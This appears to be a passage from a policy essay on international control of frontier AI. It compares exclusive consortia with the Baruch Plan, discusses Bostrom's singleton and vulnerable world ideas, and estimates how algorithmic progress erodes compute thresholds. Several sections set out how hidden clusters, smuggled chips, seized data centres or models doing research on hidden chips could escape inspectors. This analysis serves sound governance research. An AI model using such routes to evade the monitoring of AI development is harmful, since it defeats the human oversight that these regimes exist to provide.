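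Miotti and Wasil meant their compute cap to keep MAGIC's researchers out of a race. A cap that binds only members doesn't prevent one, since the governments most willing to join are probably those least likely to race. Members have to stop their own companies from exceeding the cap, check on one another and have some means of stopping a state that never joined.

An exclusive consortium is therefore a halt with one exemption, and it needs the same powers as a halt. It is harder to enforce in one respect, because a government would have to stop its own work while a laboratory largely run by its rivals continued, whereas under a full halt it could see that its rivals had stopped too.

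### How much time a lead buys

A ban might be unnecessary if outsiders were too far behind to matter. Forethought wants the project to be "decisively ahead" so that it can slow down at critical moments. The project could stop for longer if others were slower to catch up.

If the consortium can train with *k* times as much compute as a rival, and the amount of progress the rival can buy grows by a factor of *r* each year, the rival catches up with a paused consortium after

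*T* = log *k* / log *r* years.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. A rival with a constant budget can therefore buy about 3.2 times as much each year as the year before. If its budget also doubles every year, *r* is about 6.3.

| Consortium's advantage | Rival's budget stays constant | Rival's budget doubles each year |
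|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 24 months | 15 months |
| 100 times | 48 months | 30 months |

A Chinese rival might also start behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had a six-month lead. Adding this would give a consortium with three to ten times the compute a total lead of between 13 months and two and a half years.

This rough calculation probably overstates how long the consortium would stay ahead. It uses an old estimate of falling costs, made in 2023 and based partly on progress in image recognition. A rival would catch up sooner if its own AI sped up its research, and immediately if it stole the consortium's model.

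A year or two would be worth having if the scientists needed only a few short pauses, and Forethought thinks that even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. It would not be nearly enough if making superintelligence safe takes decades, as Scher and colleagues fear it might. Each further two years gained this way would multiply the cost of the largest run by ten, assuming the rival's budget stays constant. Forethought expects that run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would readily pay even that. Larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop.

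Intelsat shows that a large lead can sometimes sustain a monopoly. As Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised that they lacked the technology, so they joined on American terms. The Soviet Union started its own system in 1971, but it stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Intelsat's first agreements disallowed separate systems, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 included a procedure for allowing them. Over the next two decades, Intelsat lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables.

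That record partly supports Forethought's plan, since Intelsat's members joined for the benefits and no force was needed. But a small rival only took some of Intelsat's customers, whereas a consortium meant to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence fails if even one rival builds it.

### Paying others to hold back

Shared benefits might persuade states to hold back even when they could compete. MAGIC would start by making scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more member. Forethought's proposal would also reward states that never join. A country is "in good standing" if it verifiably refrains from unapproved training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and from attacks on members. It would get part of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty.

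The profit share is small for a great power. Forethought reserves 10% of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9% of the equity. If winning the race were worth as much as the whole project, even a 1% chance of winning would be worth more than that share. China could buy more shares, but the founders would still hold 67%. Most governments have no realistic chance of building AGI and would benefit from accepting, but the offer is least attractive to the few that could compete.

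A state that refuses also loses all AI-related trade, so the scheme relies on a sanction as well as a reward. The sanction may not stop a country that makes its own chips and expects to win.

Ho and colleagues warn that people can imitate a widely available model by training on its outputs, and that a joint project may spread dangerous technology by sharing its benefits. But if the consortium restricts access to protect its lead, it has less to offer those who refrain from developing their own models.

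States would also have to believe that the consortium would pay. Once it had superintelligence, it might be too powerful for anyone to hold to its promises. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that outsiders could threaten a single leading country with war or the loss of chipmaking parts to get access to its model. Such threats are less likely to work against a stronger coalition that controls the whole supply chain. A consortium better able to enforce its monopoly is therefore less accountable to the countries it has promised to pay. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether members could enforce their agreement at all after one of them gained a decisive advantage.

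### Votes and control of the model

Members face a similar problem with their strongest partner. Intelsat initially gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions required another 12.5% from other members, so the United States needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

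Forethought's project would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, reserve 10% for countries in good standing, and leave 23% for later investors. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could take most decisions alone. Releasing a model or enforcing the agreement would require two-thirds of the votes, which the nine founders could barely reach with their combined 67%.

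Companies may buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could make even the major decisions alone. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty text omits that condition. In either version, the United States can block enforcement against itself.

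The allies would therefore need physical safeguards. Forethought would place half the computing capacity outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. It would also encrypt the model's parameters, or weights, and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders had to agree to unlock them. A standard cryptographic method for sharing a key this way encodes it in a curve that any six points determine, and gives each founder one point. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five learn nothing about it.

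The arrangement is weakest while the model is running, because the chips need usable parameters. If American forces seized a data centre at that moment, they might copy the parameters before an ally could shut it down, and a later shutdown would not recover the copy. Forethought recommends the split only if it proves technically feasible.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules for MAGIC. A site in Singapore would avoid handing the model to the United States or China, but Singapore could not defend it against either. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would make it harder for one host to take everything but would give thieves more sites to target.

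### Power profiles

The table treats the shared research centres as one group, because none of them has powers over states.

| Power | Shared research centre | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None | Members: stated, cloud records and mutual verification. Outsiders: stated for chip supplies, otherwise implied | Members: stated, oversight of large runs. Outsiders: stated, verification for those seeking good standing |
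| Licensing | None | Members: stated, only the consortium may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders: none | Members: stated, approval above 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders: stated, as a condition of good standing |
| Sanctions | None | Members and outsiders: stated, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Members: implied, loss of benefits. Outsiders: stated, exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Seizure | None | Members: implied, each government stops its own companies. Outsiders: none | Members: stated, kill switches in the project's data centres. Outsiders: none |
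| Force | None | Members and outsiders: implied, if a government trains anyway | Members: none. Outsiders: implied, if the monopoly has to last |

MAGIC ranks at force, as the full halt does. Forethought's project also ranks at force if it has to keep its monopoly against a determined state. If it needs only a lead of a year or two, it ranks at seizure because of the kill switches. Forethought mentions strikes on data centres and war only as threats that other countries might make to stop the United States from building AGI alone. If the United States took over the project and disabled the switches, its allies would have no power left that they would plausibly use, which leaves a gap in enforcement against the member with the most to gain from a breach.

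## World authorities and singletons

A world authority would close the enforcement gap in Forethought's plan because it could overrule even the strongest state. The United States proposed something close to one in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

The proposal began as a State Department report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee assumed inspections would not be enough. An international authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread its plants across several countries so no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

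Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as American delegate, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority owns or manages all atomic activities that might threaten world security, and licenses and inspects the rest. It also has the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it knows enough to recognise misuse. Baruch pointed out that inspection is easier when only the authority may run dangerous plants, because inspectors who find anyone else running one don't have to work out what it is for.

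The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as running an unlicensed project or seizing one of the authority's plants, with no country able to veto them. He estimated that a government that seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He did not specify the penalties, but Zaidi and Dafoe include atomic attack among the possibilities.

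Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons. Countries would have to destroy their stocks within three months, the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported in a cable that evening. Each country would set the penalties in its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. Compliance checks would come only after the ban was in place, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. So the United States would have disarmed before anyone inspected the Soviet Union.

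The Soviet position later softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved an offer of permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

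Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea of an authority, since neither government was seriously trying to create one.

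Two of the obstacles would have troubled even sincere negotiators. The first was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan started with a survey of Soviet uranium but let the United States go on making bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the Americans instead. The second obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet targets for American bombers.

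Wallace also thought the argument over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote, and abolishing the veto would not help if they were unwilling to fight.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

MAGIC, the exclusive consortium, is the AI design closest to the Baruch Plan. It would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI research, but a full equivalent of the plan would also own the supply chain.

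| Baruch's authority | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Controls supplies of uranium and thorium | Controls the factories that make AI chips |
| Owns and runs plants that make bomb material | Owns and runs all data centres large enough for dangerous training |
| Has the sole right to research atomic explosives | Has the sole right to develop frontier models |
| Licenses research reactors and supplies "denatured" fuel | Licenses smaller data centres and supplies chips locked against training |

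The planners of 1946 hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by denaturing it, which meant mixing in another form of the same element. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. Locked chips would have the same role in an AI plan and might fail in the same way.

A host government could also do more with a seized data centre than with a seized atomic plant. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% efficiency, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 29 days, compared with Baruch's figure of 12 months to make a bomb. If the authority stored its best model there, the government might have the model on the first day.

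Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and nuclear weapons, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, people already use it throughout the economy, and outsiders find it harder to verify. More nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful.

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and suggests that in arms control the loss is largely symbolic. Under Baruch's plan the loss seems more than symbolic, since international managers would have run plants on national soil. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial,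 targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly, and points to the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957. Partial measures have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, but a similar record with AI would be unacceptable to someone who thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

### Singletons and the vulnerable world

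In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. All of these can solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

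Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that the world might have to leave its "semi-anarchic default condition" to survive its own inventions. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. The hypothesis is that, unless the world leaves this condition, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

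| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, which helps only in part |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first | Global governance |
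| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Much more severe global warming | Global governance |

A type 1 vulnerability calls for preventive policing because some people cannot be deterred. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the rest would still destroy eight cities. If the weapon were a disease able to kill billions, a single successful attack could kill that many.

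Bostrom illustrates the surveillance this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would review anything suspicious and could send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. A country that refused to install it would endanger all the others, so a type 1 vulnerability may also require global governance.

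In a type 2a vulnerability, the danger comes from states, so their control over their own citizens does little to reduce it. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in this category because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. On this analysis, controlling AI requires power over a few governments and companies, but does not require everyone to wear a surveillance device. If an individual could train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, enforcers would have to monitor people as well as count chips.

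Critics doubt the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it isn't clear technological development must continue. The first point is a stronger objection to type 1 vulnerabilities than to an AI race, which could end in catastrophe without anyone wanting one. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall.

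### Compelling the strongest member

A treaty has only the power its members give it. If the strongest member breaks the rules, the others must together be strong enough to stop it and willing to accept the losses. Baruch's authority would also have depended on its members, because although it would have owned plants inside the United States, only other countries' armies could have taken them back if American troops had occupied them. By Bostrom's definition, it would not have been a singleton, because it could not have prevented a threat to its supremacy.

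An authority needs coercive power of its own to compel the strongest state. Bostrom mentions the possibility of a global institution that keeps a nuclear arsenal in case a state tries to rearm. An AI authority might instead control something that no state could replace quickly, such as the keys that advanced chips need to keep working. Either way, the strongest state would have to give the authority the means to defeat it. It has little reason to do so while it is comfortably ahead, and if it waits until a rival is catching up, the rival may prefer to wait too.

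One state could also become the authority by dominating the rest. Bostrom accepts that a superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis. This would solve the coordination problem, but nobody could hold the strongest state to account.

The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which includes a right to seize chips or attack data centres in any country, falls between a treaty and a world authority. For a small country, it is a limited world authority, because an American and Chinese council would decide what AI the country may build, and the two powers could enforce the decision militarily. For the United States and China, it is a treaty, because each can block the council and neither has promised to obey a body it does not control. The two act like a singleton on this one subject when they agree, but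 no higher body can settle their disagreements.

### Abuse of power

The main objection to a world authority is that it might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom's 2005 paper lists what limits the damage when one state goes bad: competitors overtake it, foreign armies may intervene, some of its people leave, and better-run societies give reformers an example to follow. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

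Suppose any government has a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a national tyranny has a 3% chance each year of falling. In the long run, about a quarter of countries are tyrannies at any time, but each of them eventually recovers. If a world tyranny never falls, the chance that everyone is living under one is 63% after a century and 95% after three. Even if safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance would still reach 63% after a thousand years. These rates are invented, but the calculation suggests that a way of removing bad rulers matters more over the long run than careful selection at the start. Because a singleton can defeat any challenge to its supremacy, its rulers would have to be removed from within, through elections or courts that they cannot suspend.

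Bostrom offers several replies. A surveillance system could require permission from several independent bodies before it operates, and show officials only the information they need. A singleton could preserve a variety of societies within it. A system that well-meaning people build in calm times might also forestall a more dangerous one built in a crisis. But Bostrom concedes that even a system kept on standby creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The 2019 paper quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on home cameras that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Even if one government respected that rule for years, a later one could ignore it and use the same cameras.

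Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but think the risk is lower than on the current path, where AI surveillance, propaganda and policing could allow extreme concentrations of power. Bostrom's 2005 paper supports this comparison. He argues that whoever gains a decisive lead in AI might form a singleton anyway, and that a singleton that states had agreed on beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

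This reply is strongest for a halt, because the inspectors mainly watch chips and no one, including the council, gets a superintelligence. The reply is less reassuring for AI researchers, whose work the agreement restricts and whom inspectors may interview. The agreement also leaves governments free to use existing models for surveillance. The reply is much weaker for an authority on Baruch's model, because that body would develop the most powerful AI itself and so have the tool that makes a permanent tyranny possible.

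### Power profiles

All three designs in the table rank at force if they must stop a determined great power. In the two atomic plans, seizure means taking or destroying plants and bombs. A Baruch-style authority for AI could rank at seizure if it alone could switch off the chips in its data centres, which had no equivalent for uranium.

| Power | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal | Bostrom's policing and global governance |
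|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Members: stated, inspectors and uranium surveys. Outsiders: implied, the surveys are worldwide | Members: stated, but only after the ban. Outsiders: none | Everyone: stated, up to constant recording of individuals |
| Licensing | Members: stated, licences for all activities the authority does not run. Outsiders: none | None | Everyone: implied, for dangerous technologies |
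| Sanctions | Members: stated, penalties without a veto. Outsiders: implied | Members: stated, national penalties, with international sanctions left for later talks. Outsiders: none | States: implied, as a way to compel cooperation |
| Seizure | Members: stated, transfer of dangerous plants to the authority. Outsiders: implied | Members: stated, each state destroys its own bombs. Outsiders: none | States: stated, compulsory dismantling of weapons |
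| Force | Members and outsiders: implied, war by the other members | Members and outsiders: implied, through the Security Council and subject to its veto | States: stated, possibly with the authority's own nuclear arsenal |

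## Compute thresholds when algorithms keep improving

A limit on training compute becomes outdated much faster than a limit on uranium. Physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, so the planners of 1946 could expect a uranium limit to stay useful for decades. AI developers, however, keep finding better algorithms and data, which let them reach a given capability with fewer operations. If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the best model anyone can legally train will still improve every year, even if nobody cheats.

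Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. The 16 H100s that their draft leaves unmonitored need about two years to reach its ban level of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes one twenty-seventh of that compute, and the same chips reach it in about 27 days. These times and those below assume full use of the chips, and would be two and a half times as long at the 40% efficiency of earlier examples.

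### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, not the later stages in which developers teach models to reason. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at a similar 3.5-fold fall, but other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but called the method "quite unreliable". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives a best guess of tenfold a year. Aaron Scher, first author of the draft treaty, guesses twentyfold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

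The table shows how long 16 H100s would need, at each rate, to match what 10²⁴ FLOP can do when the treaty is signed. The first range is a 95% interval and the other two are 80% intervals.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | One year after signing | Three years after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, from the 2024 work | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months | 27 days |
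| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 73 days | 18 hours |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 37 days | 2 hours |

Scher's guess is about how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that another developer has already reached. Latecomers know that the capability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on the stronger model's output. This is the right measure for a treaty meant to stop existing dangerous capabilities from spreading. It probably overstates the danger of a secret project building superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet, so the project would have no one to copy.

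Scher estimated catch-up progress by taking a series of scores on a benchmark index, finding the model that had reached each score with the least training compute to date, and fitting a line through the successive records for each score. The slopes ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which a critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took as a sign that the method fails. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models had distorted the result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at sixteenfold. Other objections remained: developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and many newer models use more compute when answering. Even so, the critic expected the training compute for one recent level of performance to fall about thirteenfold in the following year, close to Scher's median.

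Some of the gain from better algorithms might disappear if a treaty stopped training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year, so the benefits of these changes kept growing, and earlier researchers mistook that growth for a steady flow of new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would have been far smaller without growth in compute.

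That would help a halt, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho points out that the conclusion extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. Ho also credits better data with much of the gain, and a small developer can get good data from a large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Already released models would still be available as teachers under any treaty. A drafter should probably plan for tenfold gains a year and treat threefold as the optimistic case.

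### What inspectors can find

A cluster of 10,000 H100s passes 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours but needs about 3.2 years to reach 10²⁷. Inspectors enforcing a ban at 10²⁷ can therefore concentrate on very large sites at first, while a ban at 10²⁴ requires them to find clusters of a few hundred chips or fewer. The higher threshold soon loses this advantage as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, 10,000 H100s could then match the results of today's 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 13 months. If they became ten times as efficient, it would take less than four months.

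Satellite detection also falls off sharply below roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents and their supporting equipment. Sites of that size have large, distinctive cooling systems, while smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. With so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the true limit could be lower. The limit also applies to electricity rather than computing, so as chips do more work per watt, a site can stay under 10 megawatts and hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

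Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first group is small enough that inspectors could plausibly visit every site, but the second is probably too large. For clusters of about 100 chips, Scher and colleagues consider sales records, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring more useful than overhead imagery.

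Another approach is to count chips and trace their owners. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. This ceiling is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. Researchers also know less about where the chips are than who owns them. Epoch AI has identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

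Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They cannot rule out that a determined effort could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. They leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, which matter more as the compute requirement falls. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

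A simple formula shows how much time better detection buys. Suppose a dangerous capability takes *D* FLOP today, the largest site that can escape notice performs *C* FLOP in a year, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The hidden site will be able to reach the capability with a year-long run after

*t* = log(*D*/*C*) / log *r* years.

Ten thousand H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the dangerous capability takes 10²⁸ FLOP today, algorithmic progress would lower the requirement to that level in 3.2 years with threefold annual gains, or 1.5 years with tenfold gains. If inspectors learned to find sites a tenth as large, they would gain another 2.1 years at the threefold rate but only one year at the tenfold rate. Investment in satellites and spies can therefore postpone the problem, but each further delay of that length requires another tenfold improvement in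 detection.

### Lower limits and tracked chips

The treaty body can respond by lowering the limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body may lower them immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. To offset three years of algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, the training ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²², and the chip limit from 16 H100s to less than one, so a university with a single server would have to move it into a monitored data centre.

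Lower compute limits require the same kinds of enforcement power, but monitoring and licensing extend to far more people, and seizure to anyone who refuses to hand over a newly forbidden cluster. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

Tracking chips from the factory depends less on the threshold, because inspectors follow each chip regardless of the size of the cluster it joins. Under the draft, they track processors and memory through manufacturing, packaging, testing and sale, until the chips are installed at a declared site. If inspectors cannot monitor a factory, it must stop making AI chips. The council may also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling. Both great powers must consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members,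 because a factory would keep supplying chips for years after its owner left the treaty.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so a project need not have one large building to find. Tracking adds the powers to monitor the chip industry and to impose sanctions on chip supply to non-members. The power to close a member's chip factory goes further and is close to seizure, except that it stops the chips from being made.

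Tracking's main weakness is that it does nothing about chips already hidden. These chips wear out, but probably more slowly than algorithms improve. If a quarter of a hidden stock failed every year while the compute requirement fell to a third, the remaining chips could still do 2.25 times as much as the whole stock could the year before. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today, but expect them to become feasible if much simpler chips are one day enough.

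### Restricting research

Lower limits and tracking do not slow the improvement of algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain free. The technical body would let some of the restricted work continue under monitoring and ban the rest. The draft aims to prevent sudden leaps as well as gradual progress. One such leap, the transformer, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 by one estimate, equal to nearly two years of threefold annual gains.

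A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so researchers need bigger clusters to learn which ideas matter. This gives inspectors a chance to intervene. If they review the code for every training run on monitored chips and reject unfamiliar methods, a secret group cannot use most of the world's computing power to apply its discoveries. Independent testers can also look for models that are more capable than their training compute would explain, but the science of predicting capabilities is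 too weak for such a result to justify more than an investigation.

Inspectors would also monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's catalogue of 28 measures adds automated code review and advance registration of research plans. For secret projects, it relies mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

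Scher guesses that making the research illegal, with prison a possible penalty, would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a gain that used to take three years would take 30 at the 10% level. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work. If the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of effort, for example, the same gain would take about nine and a half years. Even that would keep the other limits useful for roughly three times as long.

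Research limits extend monitoring from chips to people and add something like a licence for scientific projects. They are the easiest part of the treaty to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The limits are also hard to enforce in states that never joined, which have no duty to let anyone interview their scientists.

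### When models do the research

So far the danger has come from new training runs, and people have done the research behind them. Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025 that existing models were fairly safe to run, but that assumption is now out of date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites measurements showing that the length of software and research tasks frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it has grown between five and sixteen times since August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a related finding that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

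A government with a copy of a sufficiently capable model could run it on hidden chips to develop better algorithms. This would require no training run until the results were ready, so a training cap would not apply. Interviewing a few thousand scientists would not reveal the project, because software can copy itself and leaves no employment record. Scher expects that human expertise will stop being a bottleneck at that point and chips alone will be enough, which makes secret data centres the hardest problem. The same chips would also accomplish more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold a year.

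AI-run research also undermines one of the more practical ideas for monitoring declared chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting them with slow cables, which would let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model. Slow cables would not stop a model from doing AI research, however, because that is also inference.

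Researchers disagree about how far such a project could get without more chips. Tadepalli models AI research with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, conditions similar to those under a treaty that caps chips but leaves research alone. In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each unit of compute produces both grow fast enough. This happens in 49% of the simulations. The largest uncertainty is the rate of efficiency gains, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

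In this model, the size of the chip stock affects how quickly research proceeds but not whether the acceleration eventually sustains itself. If so, a small hidden site would be slower but not necessarily safe. However, the model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models, which a hidden site would lack. Ho leans towards thinking that such shortages would prevent runaway progress. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of AI researchers and recombining the results could also hold it back. The 49% is therefore best read as a reason not to assume that a cap on chips will stop progress, and not as the odds that a secret project would succeed.

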